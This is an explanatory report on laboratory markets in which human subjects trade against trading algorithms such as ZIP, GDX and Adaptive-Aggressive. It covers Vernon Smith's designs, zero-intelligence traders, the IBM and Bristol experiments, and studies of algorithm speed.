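# Laboratory markets where people trade with algorithms, and what they show about mixed groups of humans and AI agents

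## What does a laboratory market measure, and why put algorithms in one?

A laboratory market is a small market that an experimenter sets up to study trading under controlled conditions. The subjects, usually students, buy and sell an invented good or share for an hour or two and earn real money based on how well they trade. Economists have run such markets since the middle of the twentieth century. In 2001 researchers at IBM published the first experiment in which people traded against software, and a small literature has since developed on mixed markets, where human subjects and algorithms trade with each other. In this report, an algorithm is any program that places orders without a person approving each one. Many papers use the terms robot, bot or agent instead, and hybrid market for a mixed market.

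People and algorithms have long traded with each other on real exchanges. *Studies of interactions between human traders and Algorithmic Trading Systems*, a 2011 review by Marco De Luca and colleagues for a UK government Foresight project, cites common estimates that algorithms executed 30 to 70 percent of trades on the major European and US stock exchanges. Trading there is anonymous, so traders never know whether the other party is a person.

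Exchange records are a poor guide to how algorithms affect a market, because nobody knows a share's true value and so nobody can say for certain whether algorithms push the price toward it or away from it. Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues (2024) point out in *Humans in charge of trading robots* that the records also contain only quotes and trades, so an algorithm that waits for a price that never comes does not appear in them. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the value of the good and logs every order and every program. Nearly all experiments on mixed markets use one of two designs, and the economist Vernon Smith helped develop both.

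### The market with induced values

Smith (1962), in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*, reported ten experiments, begun in 1955 and run mostly with undergraduates. He randomly divided each group into buyers and sellers and gave everyone a card with a private number on it. A buyer's number was the most he could pay for one unit of a fictitious commodity, and a seller's was the least she could accept. Economists now call this private worth or cost an induced value. The experimenter sets it and pays participants real money based on it. A buyer with a value of 100 who pays 70 earns 30.

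The students traded in a continuous double auction, a market in which anyone can post or accept a buying or selling price at any moment. Almost every major financial exchange uses some form of it. In Smith's classroom, a student raised a hand and shouted a price, and anyone on the other side of the market could accept it. Each trading period lasted five to ten minutes. A deal bound both parties, who then sat out the rest of the period. Smith reopened the market several times with the same cards so that the students could learn from the prices they had seen.

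Experiments today run the auction on networked computers, and an order book replaces the shouting. The order book lists the offers to buy (bids) and to sell (asks) that nobody has yet accepted. Suppose it holds bids at 55 and 62 and asks at 75 and 81. A buyer who wants a unit immediately can send a market order, which trades at once at the best price, here 75. A more patient buyer can send a limit order, an offer to trade at a stated price or better, such as a bid of 63. That bid goes ahead of the 62 and waits for a seller. Traders who post offers and wait are makers, and traders who accept posted offers are takers. The difference between the best bid and the best ask is the bid–ask spread.

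Because the experimenter wrote the cards, they also know what economic theory predicts. Suppose three buyers value a unit at 100, 80 and 50, and three sellers have costs of 40, 60 and 90. At a price of 55, two buyers want to buy but only one seller will sell. At 85, only one buyer wants to buy and two sellers will sell. The numbers match only between 60 and 80, with two willing buyers and two willing sellers, so the equilibrium price lies in that range.

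The surplus from a trade is the buyer's value minus the seller's cost. The price doesn't affect the surplus, because a higher price only moves money from the buyer to the seller. The largest possible total surplus here is 80, which the market reaches when the buyers with values of 100 and 80 trade with the sellers with costs of 40 and 60. Allocative efficiency is the share of this maximum that the traders achieve.

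| Who trades with whom (value with cost) | Total surplus | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 100 with 40, 80 with 60 | 60 + 20 = 80 | 100% |
| 100 with 60, 50 with 40 | 40 + 10 = 50 | 62.5% |
| 100 with 90, 80 with 60, 50 with 40 | 10 + 20 + 10 = 40 | 50% |

Every trade in the table leaves both parties better off, so no trader could detect a mistake from his own card. In the 62.5 percent outcome, surplus is 30 below the maximum because a unit went to the buyer who valued it at 50 instead of the buyer who valued it at 80. The 50 percent outcome has the most trades and the least surplus, so a large number of trades doesn't show that a market is efficient.

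Efficiency also doesn't measure who gets the gains. If the buyer who values the good at 100 pays 45 to the seller whose cost is 40, the buyer earns 55 and the seller earns 5. At a price of 95, the buyer earns 5 and the seller earns 55, but efficiency is the same. A mixed market can therefore be perfectly efficient even when the algorithms earn nearly all the surplus, so researchers have to look at earnings separately to see how people fare.

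What struck Smith was how few traders the theory needed. His first test had eleven buyers and eleven sellers, a predicted price of $2.00 and a predicted volume of six trades a period. The cards would have permitted prices anywhere from $0.75 to $3.25. The students, who knew only their own cards and what they heard in the room, never traded below $1.70 or above $2.25, and the average price over five periods went from $1.80 to $1.86, $2.02, $2.03 and $2.03. To measure convergence Smith used a coefficient that later studies have kept:

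α = 100 × σ₀ / P₀

Here P₀ is the predicted equilibrium price and σ₀ is the standard deviation of the actual prices around it. In the first test, α fell from 11.8 percent in the opening period to 3.5 percent in the last.

Two of Smith's other tests explain features of the later experiments. In one, every seller held a card for $3.10, so a sale at the equilibrium price earned a seller nothing. Prices stayed about 20 cents above equilibrium, even after Smith reduced demand. He had not paid these students. When he repeated the test for cash, the market reached equilibrium by the second period, and every trade in the third took place at $3.10. Experimenters have paid for performance ever since. In the other test, Smith let only the sellers call out prices. Of all ten markets, this one most clearly failed to converge, and it tended to favour the buyers, who revealed little about how eager they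 were. The trading rules evidently mattered a good deal, regardless of who was trading.

### The asset market and its bubbles

Smith's buyers could not resell what they bought, so they could not speculate. Smith, Suchanek and Williams (1988), in *Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets*, studied an asset that traders could keep or resell. The asset lasted 15 periods (30 in some sessions) and paid a dividend at the end of each. The dividend was random but the same for every holder, and everyone knew the probability distribution it was drawn from.

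The version that Asparouhova and colleagues ran follows the original closely and has convenient numbers. Eight people start with shares and cash: half of them get 20 shares and $100 in experimental money, the other half 12 shares and $160. Each dividend is $0, $0.25, $0.50 or $1.25 with equal chance, which makes $0.50 on average. After the last dividend the share is worthless. Its fundamental value, the expected sum of the remaining payments, is therefore 15 × 0.50 = $7.50 in the first period and falls by $0.50 each period. In period *p* it equals

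FV = 0.50 × (16 − *p*)

or $4.00 in period 8 and $0.50 in period 15. At these values both kinds of starting portfolio are worth $250.

The share is worth the same to every trader in this market, apart from differences in their taste for risk. Dividends alone determine how much money the group earns, and trading only redistributes it. Because trading creates almost no gains for allocative efficiency to measure, researchers look at the price instead.

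The price usually doesn't step down with the fundamental value, even though that value takes only simple arithmetic to work out. In 14 of their 22 experiments, Smith, Suchanek and Williams saw a bubble, meaning a sustained period of prices well above fundamental value, followed by a crash. Typically the price holds steady or climbs for several periods while the fundamental value falls, and then drops steeply as the end of the market approaches.

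Mispricing is the distance between the trading price and the fundamental value, and it comes in two versions. Asparouhova and colleagues compute average mispricing in a period with N trades at prices P₁ to P_N as

average mispricing = (1/N) × Σ (Pₙ − FV)

Absolute mispricing ignores the sign of each gap:

absolute mispricing = (1/N) × Σ |Pₙ − FV|

Suppose the fundamental value in period 8 is $4.00 and two trades take place, at $3.00 and $5.00. Average mispricing is zero because the errors cancel, while absolute mispricing is $1.00. With trades at $6.00 and $7.00, both measures give $2.50. The average shows whether the share is overpriced or underpriced, but only the absolute measure shows how far off the prices are. The difference matters when an experiment reports that algorithms "improved" prices, because an algorithm that turns steady overpricing into large swings around the fundamental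 value improves the average but may not improve absolute mispricing.

As to why people pay too much, the 1988 study offers a clue in the flow of orders. Smith, Suchanek and Williams regressed the change in the mean price from one period to the next on the previous period's excess bids, the number of bids minus the number of offers. Their results support an equation of the form

change in price = −(expected dividend) + β × (excess bids), with β above zero.

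When bids and offers balance, the price drops by one expected dividend, just as the fundamental value does. When bids outnumber offers, the price drops by less or rises. The paper interprets the surplus of bids as demand from traders who expect to resell at a profit. Nothing in the dividends justifies this expectation, so traders either bring it with them or form it among themselves. An algorithm could plausibly strengthen or weaken it, which has made the design attractive for mixed markets.

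Asparouhova and colleagues list variations in which bubbles still form, including short selling (selling borrowed shares), a futures market and professional traders as subjects. In the 1988 experiments, the tendency to bubble weakened as traders gained experience. Porter and Smith, in *Stock Market Bubbles in the Laboratory*, concluded from seven years of replications that only experience shared by the same group of traders reliably brings trading at fundamental value. A group that trades first without algorithms and then with them would therefore probably show smaller bubbles the second time even if the algorithms had no effect. To avoid this problem, Asparouhova and colleagues gave each subject only one treatment and compared different groups.

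### Traders who choose at random

The experiment that most changed how economists interpret these markets had no human traders. Sunder (2023) describes its origin in *The importance of structural rationality*. The press blamed computer trading for the 1987 stock market crash. Shyam Sunder doubted this and set up a course on program trading at Carnegie Mellon University to find out how such programs behave in a double auction. Twelve students, six buyers and six sellers, first traded by hand in a market with an equilibrium between $82 and $86, and prices soon settled in the low $80s. The students then wrote programs to trade in their place. With the programs trading, prices started near $100 and reached the same range, but were more volatile. The students wanted to compete against a program from their teacher, so Sunder and Dan Gode wrote one.

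Gode and Sunder's "zero-intelligence trader" was a program consisting of a single line of code. As a seller, it picked a random number between its cost and $200, with every number equally likely, and posted it as an ask. As a buyer, it picked a number between zero and its value in the same way and posted it as a bid. The program had no memory, did not learn and did not try to maximise profit. Its only constraint was that it could not propose a price that would mean a loss.

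Prices in a market of twelve such programs converged to near the equilibrium price, and the market was about 99 percent efficient, virtually the same as when students traded by hand. Gode and Sunder suspected a bug and spent months looking for it, but none of the many bugs they found changed the result. They published the result in Gode and Sunder (1993), *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero Intelligence Traders*. When they removed the no-loss constraint and let the programs bid anything, the orderly price pattern disappeared.

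The three buyers and three sellers from the earlier example make it easier to see how random numbers can do so well. Keep the ceiling of 200, and let a buyer with value *v* and a seller with cost *c* each draw one price. They can trade if the bid is at least as high as the ask, which happens with probability

(*v* − *c*)² / (2*v* × (200 − *c*))

This probability is 11.25 percent for the buyer at 100 and the seller at 40, and 0.625 percent for the buyer at 50 and the same seller, so the harmful trade is 18 times less likely on any one draw than the most valuable one. The budget of the buyer at 50 keeps his bids low, and the auction gives priority to higher bids, so he tends to be left out of the market without knowing that he should stay out.

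Sunder generalises this by sorting lost surplus into three causes. Traders may accept losses, they may fail to strike deals that would benefit both sides, or outsiders may displace traders who have more to gain. The budget constraint removes the first cause, and repeated quoting removes most of the second. Displacement remains, but its effect is limited because outsiders with low values, who would reduce the total surplus most, rarely win. Those who often win have values close to those of the people they displace, so little surplus is lost. In a simplified market with one worthwhile trade and any number of outsiders, the worst expected efficiency of random traders is 50 percent if everyone quotes only once, and about 81 percent if they may keep quoting.

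An efficiency of 99 percent in a mixed market is therefore weak evidence that the people or the algorithms are trading cleverly, because random traders under the same rules would score about as well. Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, explains that when strategy is taken out of the traders, any regularity that remains must come from the market mechanism. Random traders thus provide a baseline, and a result is evidence about the participants to the extent that it departs from that baseline.

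Some results do depart from it. Bao, Nekrasova and colleagues note in their survey, *Algorithmic trading in experimental markets with human traders*, that prices among human traders flatten out near equilibrium while prices among random traders keep bouncing around it. Equally efficient markets can also divide the surplus very differently. LiCalzi and colleagues replicated Gode and Sunder's 99 percent result and found that it depends crucially on the program's rule that each transaction cancels all unaccepted bids and asks, so that everyone has to draw a new price. If anything, this strengthens the case that the rules produce the efficiency, but it makes the result less general than the 99 percent figure suggests.

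The same caution applies to bubbles, which can form without human psychology. A budget constraint does not tie the price of a long-lived asset to its fundamental value. In 2006 simulations that Bao and colleagues summarise, John Duffy and Utku Ünver produced bubbles and crashes like those in human markets using programs that bid almost at random, with a pull toward the previous period's average price, so we can't tell what kind of trader produced a price chart from its shape alone.

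### Three ways to put an algorithm into the experiment

For a long time, hardly any laboratory markets combined human traders and programs. Foresight's review suggests that experimental economists were interested in people, and that researchers who simulated markets used software to represent people, not as a trader in its own right. Suitable trading software was also scarce. Experiments that do combine them differ in who controls the algorithm, which determines what a comparison with an all-human market can establish.

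In most laboratory markets with algorithms, the researcher runs the algorithm, choosing its strategy, how many copies trade and how fast they react. The researcher can then repeat the session with one of these changed. This gives the clearest evidence about a particular algorithm, but that algorithm may be nothing like the ones traders would use.

In other experiments, the subjects decide whether to use an algorithm, which kind, and when to switch it off. Asparouhova and colleagues used this design. The subjects' choices determine the mix of algorithms, which is closer to how a real exchange works. But this makes cause and effect harder to identify, since people who choose to run an algorithm may differ from those who trade by hand.

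In a third kind of experiment, the researcher tells subjects that an algorithm is or may be present, although none takes part. Any difference from an ordinary human market is then an announcement effect, a change in human trading caused by the information alone. These sessions also help researchers interpret experiments in which subjects know they face a real algorithm. In those experiments, prices can move because of the algorithm's orders or because people trade differently when they know about it, and researchers cannot separate the two effects from those sessions alone.

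## Do algorithms earn more than the people they trade with?

In the first experiments that put people and algorithms in the same market, the algorithms earned about a fifth more than the people. IBM ran six sessions and the University of Bristol ran nine, each with six people.

### The IBM experiment

*Agent-human interactions in the continuous double auction* (Das, Hanson and colleagues, 2001) describes the first sessions, held at IBM's T. J. Watson laboratory. Six people and six algorithms traded in a computerised double auction with induced values. Each group had three buyers and three sellers, and each algorithm had a human counterpart with the same values or costs, so neither group started with an advantage. The experimenters changed the values three times during a session, which moved the equilibrium price, and the traders had to find it again.

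Without a delay, the algorithms would have finished trading before a person could type an order, so the experimenters made them pause between actions. In the fast setting, each pause lasted about one second but ended early if anyone posted an offer or traded. In the slow setting, each pause lasted about five seconds, and only a trade could end it early. Four sessions used a fast version of the Gjerstad-Dickhaut algorithm, one used a fast version of the Zero-Intelligence Plus (ZIP) algorithm, and one used a slow version of ZIP.

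The algorithms earned more than the people in all six of IBM's experiments. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design*, a 2009 survey, puts the lead at about 20 percent. The IBM team also measured each trader's individual efficiency, which is the trader's actual profit divided by the profit they would make if every trade took place at the equilibrium price. Traders can score above 100 percent by buying below that price or selling above it. According to Foresight's review, the algorithms averaged 102.6 percent and the people 87.6 percent, a lead of 17 percent. The review also gives average surpluses of 10,381 and 7,358, which would be a 41 percent lead. Because the algorithms and people had matched values, the two comparisons should roughly agree, so one of those averages is probably wrong, and 17 to 20 percent is the safer estimate.

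The efficiency scores also give an idea of where the people's missing profit went. Both groups could have earned the same amount at the equilibrium price, but the people earned 12.4 points less than that and the algorithms 2.6 points more. Nobody earned the other 9.8 points, because worthwhile trades never happened or units went to the wrong buyers. On balance, the algorithms gained only about a fifth of what the people failed to earn.

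The result surprised the team because all-human and all-algorithm markets had both come close to perfect efficiency in earlier experiments, which seemed to leave little room for one group to beat the other. The team was also surprised that prices stayed far from equilibrium instead of converging as they had in those experiments. Either buyers consistently did better than sellers or the reverse, and the survey found no convincing explanation for this in the paper.

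The IBM paper suggested that the financial impact of machine superiority "might be measured in billions of dollars annually", and newspapers around the world picked up the story. This was based on only six sessions, each of which counts as one observation because the people in it all react to the same prices. If people and algorithms were equally good, the algorithms would still win all six sessions one time in 64. The result is therefore fairly strong evidence that the algorithms did better, but weak evidence of how much better. It is even weaker evidence of which algorithm was better, since ZIP was used in only two sessions, at different speeds.

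### How the algorithms choose a price

Dave Cliff developed ZIP at Hewlett-Packard's laboratories in Bristol in the 1990s. He had shown that Gode and Sunder's random traders find the equilibrium price only under certain patterns of buyers' values and sellers' costs. They miss it, for example, when every seller has the same cost, as in Smith's test with the $3.10 cards. Cliff wanted to know how little a trader would have to learn to do better.

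A ZIP trader stores two numbers, its limit value (the unit's induced value) and a profit margin. It quotes

price = limit value × (1 + margin)

A seller's margin is zero or positive and a buyer's is zero or negative, so neither ever proposes a loss. After each event in the market, the trader decides whether to change its margin and by how much. A ZIP seller reacts as follows:

- If a trade takes place above its own ask, it raises its margin, because it could have charged more.
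- If another seller accepts a bid below its ask, it lowers its margin, because buyers are getting the good more cheaply elsewhere.
- If another seller's lower ask finds no buyer, it also lowers its margin, because its own higher ask has even less chance.

Buyers follow the same rules in reverse. The size of the change depends on a learning rate between 0 and 1, which sets how far the trader moves toward the price it has just observed. Suppose a seller has a cost of 100 and a margin of 0.20, so it asks 120. Another seller then accepts a bid of 110. With a learning rate of 0.3,

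new ask = 120 + 0.3 × (110 − 120) = 117

and the margin falls to 0.17. A second trade of the same kind would bring the ask to 114.9. The full algorithm adds a small random perturbation, and a momentum term that carries over part of earlier changes so that one odd trade doesn't throw the price off course. For markets where offers stay in an order book, researchers also gave ZIP a timer. If nothing happens for a while, the trader moves its price toward the best offer on the other side.

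The Gjerstad-Dickhaut rule (GD), which the economists Steven Gjerstad and John Dickhaut published in 1998, takes more computation. A GD trader keeps a list of recent offers and trades and uses it to estimate the chance that someone will accept any given price. For a buyer who is considering a bid of *p*, the estimate is

f(*p*) = (T + A) / (T + A + R)

T is the number of accepted bids at *p* or lower, A is the number of asks at *p* or lower, and R is the number of rejected bids at *p* or higher. Sellers would probably accept *p* if they have accepted or asked for less, and would probably reject it if they have rejected more. The trader uses a smooth curve to estimate the chance of acceptance at prices between those on its list. It then multiplies the chance at each price by the surplus it would earn, and picks the price with the highest product.

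Suppose a buyer's value is 100. Sellers have recently accepted bids of 65, 68 and 70, ignored bids of 60 and 72, and posted asks of 80 and 85.

| Bid | T + A | R | Estimated chance | Surplus if accepted | Expected surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 2 | 0% | 40 | 0 |
| 65 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 35 | 17.5 |
| 70 | 3 | 1 | 75% | 30 | 22.5 |
| 80 | 4 | 0 | 100% | 20 | 20 |

The buyer bids 70. It could certainly buy a unit at 80, but the extra surplus from buying at 70 outweighs the one-in-four chance of missing the trade.

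The IBM team had to adapt GD to an order book, where an offer can wait indefinitely and so never counts as rejected. Their version treats an offer as rejected after a grace period and gives recent events more weight than old ones. Neither ZIP nor GD contains a model of people or a way to detect whether an order came from a person.

### The Bristol replications

Nobody repeated the IBM experiment for ten years, until Marco De Luca and Dave Cliff, by then both at the University of Bristol, did so. One of their co-authors on Foresight's review went through more than 150 papers that cite the experiment and found no earlier replication. *Human-Agent Auction Interactions* (De Luca and Cliff, 2011) reports nine sessions on a network of cheap laptops, three for each of three algorithms. Peng and colleagues have since replicated part of the IBM design.

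ZIP was one of them. Another was GDX, a descendant of GD that IBM published in 2002. GD looks only at the trade in front of it, while GDX also considers what it could earn by waiting. With *m* units left to trade and *n* moments left to trade them in, it chooses the price that maximises

f(*p*) × [surplus now + γV(*m* − 1, *n* − 1)] + [1 − f(*p*)] × γV(*m*, *n* − 1)

V is the value of being in a given position, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts future earnings. The first part covers the case where the offer succeeds and the trader moves on to its next unit, and the second covers the case where it fails and the trader still has the unit but less time. When γ is zero, GDX is the same as GD.

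The last of the three was Adaptive-Aggressive (AA), which Perukrishnen Vytelingum designed for his doctoral thesis at the University of Southampton. An AA trader estimates the equilibrium price from recent trades and decides how aggressively to trade around it. An aggressive buyer bids above the estimate to get a deal sooner, while a passive one bids below it and waits. Trades at unexpectedly high prices make an AA buyer more aggressive and an AA seller less so.

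The sessions followed IBM's layout, again with matched values. Each session had ten three-minute rounds. In each round, every trader had 13 units to buy or sell one at a time, starting with the most profitable. The equilibrium price changed every two rounds. None of the subjects had traded electronically for a living, and each took part only once, after less than half an hour of briefing and practice.

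| Algorithm (3 sessions each) | Algorithms' efficiency | People's efficiency | Algorithms' lead in profit | Market efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 107.8% | 86.7% | 27% | 97.8% |
| GDX | 104.0% | 86.6% | 23% | 95.4% |
| ZIP | 101.4% | 94.1% | 9% | 97.8% |

The algorithms' average lead over the people was 20 percent, the same as in the survey's account of the IBM sessions. People did about equally badly against AA and GDX. AA earned more than GDX because it captured more of the profit that people missed, so less of the total surplus was lost.

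Each of these averages covers only three sessions, so it can hide large differences between them. A companion paper, *Agent-Human Interactions in the Continuous Double Auction, Redux* (De Luca and Cliff, 2011), lists four sessions individually. ZIP led by 5 and 11 percent in its two sessions, and GDX by 36 and 35 percent. The two papers give identical average trading times for these algorithms, so the four sessions are very probably among the nine behind the averages. If so, the results of the third GDX session can be calculated from the average and the other two, and they come to about 99 percent efficiency for the algorithms and 100 percent for the people. GDX's average lead of 23 percent would then combine two sessions in which it led by a wide margin and one in which the algorithms and the people did about equally well.

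The Bristol sessions reproduced IBM's finding on earnings better than its finding on prices. With ZIP and AA in the market, prices moved toward the equilibrium in every round, but with GDX they often settled somewhat below it. The imbalance between buyers and sellers reappeared. In four of the nine sessions, the six most successful traders were all buyers or all sellers, and in another four, five of the six were on the same side. This pattern never appeared in the markets the researchers ran with algorithms alone.

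De Luca and Cliff think that people start the imbalance and algorithms spread it. When a round opened with low prices, the human sellers cut their asks to match, and the algorithms, which learn from recent prices, then lowered their prices too. One human seller told the researchers that he had tried to wait until prices recovered. But the other sellers kept undercutting each other, and by the time he started to trade, most of the buyers with high values had finished trading. His plan could have worked if the other human sellers had also waited.

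### The dispute over the best algorithm

AA had the largest lead over people and also won more than nine out of ten simulated contests against each of the other algorithms. De Luca and Cliff concluded that it "may offer the best performance of any published bidding strategy". IBM researchers had made almost the same claim about GDX nine years earlier.

Cliff later helped to overturn the claim. A 2015 master's thesis by Daniel Vach had tested the algorithms in different proportions and found that AA sometimes lost. When one ZIP trader faced five AA traders, ZIP's efficiency was 99.5 percent and AA's was 88.5 percent. Cliff (2019) then ran 3.4 million simulated sessions for *Exhaustive Testing of Trader-agents in Realistically Dynamic Continuous Double Auction Markets*. AA did well when the equilibrium price stayed constant or jumped only occasionally. When the price moved continuously, as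 it does on real exchanges, AA earned less than ZIP. It also earned less than Shaver, a rule that only improves on the best existing offer by a penny whenever it can do so without a loss. Cliff concluded that AA's design suited the kind of market Smith had invented in the 1950s, and that researchers had kept testing in such markets out of habit.

*Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate* (Snashall and Cliff, 2019) shows that AA did not consistently beat the other algorithms even in the simple markets from Vytelingum's own tests. Snashall and Cliff ran every possible mix of four algorithms among 32 traders, for more than a million sessions in all, compared with the about 25,000 Vytelingum had reported. When the equilibrium price was fixed, GDX and AA came out close together, with GDX slightly ahead in three of four sets of tests. When the price changed during the session, GDX had the higher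 average in all nine kinds of market.

Even that ranking depends on the simulator. Most simulators pause the market while an algorithm calculates, however long it takes. Snashall and Cliff measured response times of about 78 microseconds for GDX and 5 for ZIP. In *Which Trading Agent is Best?*, Rollins and Cliff (2020) ran the algorithms in parallel, so the market could move while one of them was still calculating. In the old simulator, AA came first, followed by GDX, ZIP and Gode and Sunder's random trader. In the parallel version, ZIP came first and GDX last, behind the random trader. GDX had already done worse against ZIP in real time in the companion paper from Bristol, winning 654 of 970 contests, compared with 985 of 999 when the algorithms took turns.

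These simulations make it unwise to call any of the algorithms the best, because an algorithm's profit depends on the other traders and on the conditions. They don't cast doubt on the finding that algorithms out-earned novices, because no people took part in the simulations.

A tournament at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico, had shown this ten years before the IBM experiment. Researchers and people from industry entered 30 programs in a computerised double auction in 1990 and 1991, and the organisers awarded prizes in proportion to trading profit. The economist Todd Kaplan won with a program that hardly negotiated. It waited until the others had moved their bids and asks close enough together, then took the deal. In *Characterizing effective trading strategies*, Rust, Miller and Palmer (1994) found that this rule of thumb did significantly better than programs that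 predicted prices statistically or used sophisticated learning algorithms.

The sniper needs other traders to post the offers it accepts. The organisers later ran simulations in which profitable programs multiplied and unprofitable ones became rarer. According to the 2009 survey, snipers spread because they did better than the other programs while the mix was balanced, but they performed poorly once they were the majority. Most traders were then waiting for someone else to make an offer, so there were few offers to accept, and the population went through cycles of ups and downs. In later tests at IBM, both GD and ZIP beat the sniper.

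The algorithms' leads over people must also depend on the mix of traders. These leads come from markets where half the traders were algorithms, all running the same program, and the other half were people, mostly beginners. A market with one algorithm among eleven people, or with several kinds of algorithm competing to profit from the same mistakes, could produce a quite different result.

### Speed, error and strategy

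The algorithms in these experiments differed from the people in at least three ways: they acted faster, carried out their rules without mistakes, and followed a particular strategy. Because the sessions changed all three at once, we can't tell how much each contributed to earnings, although some details help.

Foresight's review attributes the algorithms' lead mainly to speed. In the Bristol sessions, everyone received their most profitable units first and the whole supply arrived at the start of the round, so quick traders could choose from the best opportunities. Trades between two algorithms were concentrated in the opening seconds, while trades between two people were spread more evenly over the round. When the experimenters released units gradually in further sessions for the review, the algorithms' lead was less clear. However, people also did worse than the algorithms in IBM's one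 slow session, in which the algorithms acted only every five seconds or after a trade. Later experiments varied reaction times more systematically.

The IBM team suspected human error. The subjects improved as they got used to the trading software, as one would expect if clumsiness and inexperience were part of the problem. The large unearned surplus also fits this explanation, because a person who overlooks a good offer or prices a unit badly can lose money without an algorithm gaining it. Bristol's payment scheme may also have made people trade worse. Each subject received £20 for taking part, and the best two got bonuses of £40 and £20. Someone in the middle of the field therefore had no financial reason to seek a slightly better price, and someone near the top had a reason to gamble.

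The best evidence that strategy mattered is that the three algorithms at Bristol had very different leads even though they ran on the same one-second timer. AA seems to have got ahead by profiting from people's mistakes. In the record of offers, some AA traders held back their first units while the price was settling and became more aggressive only gradually. Meanwhile, people sold too cheaply or paid too much, and the AA traders on the other side of the market took those trades. ZIP's offers stayed close to the current price, so it profited less from such mistakes.

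Still, neither the Bristol sessions nor IBM's support a ranking of the algorithms. The gap between the best and worst algorithms at Bristol was 18 percentage points, but the three GDX sessions probably differed from each other by twice as much. The modified GD algorithm regularly beat ZIP in IBM's all-machine markets, but against people ZIP had a slightly higher average efficiency, 103.0 percent compared with 102.3 percent.

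## What happens when algorithms act faster than people can?

The IBM team slowed its algorithms to roughly human speed, but algorithms on real exchanges can act within thousandths of a second. Some researchers think markets behave differently at such speeds. The best-known claim comes from *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), in which the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues searched stock prices for very short crashes and spikes. They defined a crash as a fall of more than 0.8 percent (40 cents on a $50 share) in which the price ticked down at least ten times before ticking up. A spike was the equivalent rise. Gizmodo's *A new digital world is emerging that's too fast for us* reported that they found 18,520 such events shorter than 1.5 seconds between January 2006 and February 2011, or about ten a day. Events became more common as their duration fell below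 human reaction times.

A person needs about a second to notice a signal and physically react to it. Johnson and colleagues inferred that, below around this timescale, the market changes from one where people and algorithms trade with each other to one where only algorithms trade. In the University of Miami's press release *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), Johnson attributes the crashes to many algorithms that start behaving alike and form a "cyber mob" that attacks one part of the market.

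News is an unlikely cause of these events. Cartlidge and Cliff (2018) point out in *Modelling complex financial markets using real-time human-agent trading experiments* that news could explain a price that jumps from $100 to $101 and returns within a second only if two opposite pieces of news of about equal weight arrived within that second. People may still be involved, because the price record shows how fast prices moved but doesn't identify who traded. Nobody can respond to a crash that lasts half a second, but during the crash an algorithm can accept a limit order that a person posted a minute earlier.

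In a laboratory, the experimenter knows who is on each side of every trade. John Cartlidge and Dave Cliff therefore looked for the change, which they named the "robot phase transition", in a laboratory market where people and algorithms traded together. In physics, a phase transition is an abrupt change of state, such as water freezing.

### The Bristol sessions and a software fault

The Bristol group had already begun varying the speed of algorithms in 2011. In *Too Fast Too Furious*, Cartlidge, Szostek and colleagues (2012) put six people and six Adaptive-Aggressive (AA) algorithms with matched values in each 20-minute market. New units to buy or sell arrived throughout the session instead of all at the start. After each action, the algorithms paused for 0.1 seconds in fast sessions and 10 seconds in slow ones. Three fast and four slow sessions produced usable results, with 42 people in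 all.

The UK government's Foresight project then commissioned a larger study, which Cartlidge and Cliff (2012) describe in *Exploring the "robot phase transition" in experimental human-algorithmic markets*. On each of two days in March 2012, 24 students traded in four groups of six. Some studied computer science and others belonged to a student investment society. Each group traded for six ten-minute rounds and changed seats between rounds. The algorithms' sleep time was 0.1, 1, 5 or 10 seconds. Everyone received £25, and each day's two highest earners won iPads worth £400, so subjects again had a reason to gamble for the top places.

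The first day's results puzzled Cartlidge and Cliff because trades kept taking place more than 5 percent away from the equilibrium price and the people earned far more than the algorithms. The researchers checked the program and found a fault. Whenever the bid–ask spread was narrower than 15 percent of the best ask, the algorithm accepted the best offer on the other side unless this meant a loss. For example, if the best bid is 240 and the best ask is 270, the spread is 11 percent of the ask, so a faulty buyer with a unit worth 300 would pay 270 at once, even if it estimated the equilibrium price at 255. The researchers lowered the threshold to 1 percent and ran the second day with new students. One round failed when a trader's screen crashed, which left 23 rounds.

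The 2011 sessions had used the same faulty program. The table compares all three sets of sessions. Efficiency is again measured relative to the profit at the equilibrium price.

| Sessions | Sleep time | Runs | Algorithms' efficiency | People's efficiency | Market efficiency | Algorithms' lead in profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, faulty | 0.1 s | 3 | 96.6% | 90.6% | 93.6% | 6.4% |
| 2011, faulty | 10 s | 4 | 95.7% | 96.3% | 96.0% | −0.6% |
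| 7 March 2012, faulty | all four | 24 | 88.7% | 99.4% | 94% | −11.3% |
| 21 March 2012, corrected | 0.1 s | 6 | 99.2% | 97.5% | 98.4% | 1.8% |
| 21 March 2012, corrected | 1 s | 5 | 99.1% | 97.7% | 98.4% | 1.4% |
| 21 March 2012, corrected | 5 s | 6 | 99.0% | 97.2% | 98.1% | 1.8% |
| 21 March 2012, corrected | 10 s | 6 | 98.5% | 98.1% | 98.3% | 0.4% |

The leads for 2011 are calculated from the efficiencies in the table. The 2018 chapter reports 3.2 and −0.3 percent, which are half the values its own formula gives.

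### Do faster algorithms make the market worse?

In the 2011 sessions, the algorithms earned about the same whether they were fast or slow, but people's efficiency was almost six points lower when the algorithms were fast, which lowered the efficiency of the whole market. Prices also stayed further from equilibrium in every part of the session when the algorithms were fast. Cartlidge and Cliff think very fast algorithms may have confused people.

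The result disappeared in the corrected sessions. At every algorithm speed, market efficiency was between 98.1 and 98.4 percent, and Smith's α, which measures how far prices are from equilibrium, fell from about 10 percent to about 1 percent. Cartlidge and Cliff wrote in 2012 that readers should regard the conclusions of both *Too Fast Too Furious* and Foresight's 2011 review with "extreme doubt" until someone replicated them independently.

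In 2018 Cartlidge and Cliff partly returned to the earlier view. They argued that the fault alone could not explain the 2011 result, because it hurt people only when the algorithms were fast. In their view, people can steady a market in which slow algorithms behave oddly, but fast algorithms overwhelm them. A 2016 pilot study in Ningbo, China, partly supported this. When the researchers allowed ZIP algorithms to propose trades at a loss, prices reached equilibrium if the algorithms paused for 10 seconds but not if they paused for 0.1 seconds. Cartlidge and Cliff also compare the 2011 sessions with the collapse of the trading firm Knight Capital, whose faulty software made 4 million trades in 45 minutes in August 2012 and lost $440 million. They suggest that the market might have absorbed the same fault at a lower speed.

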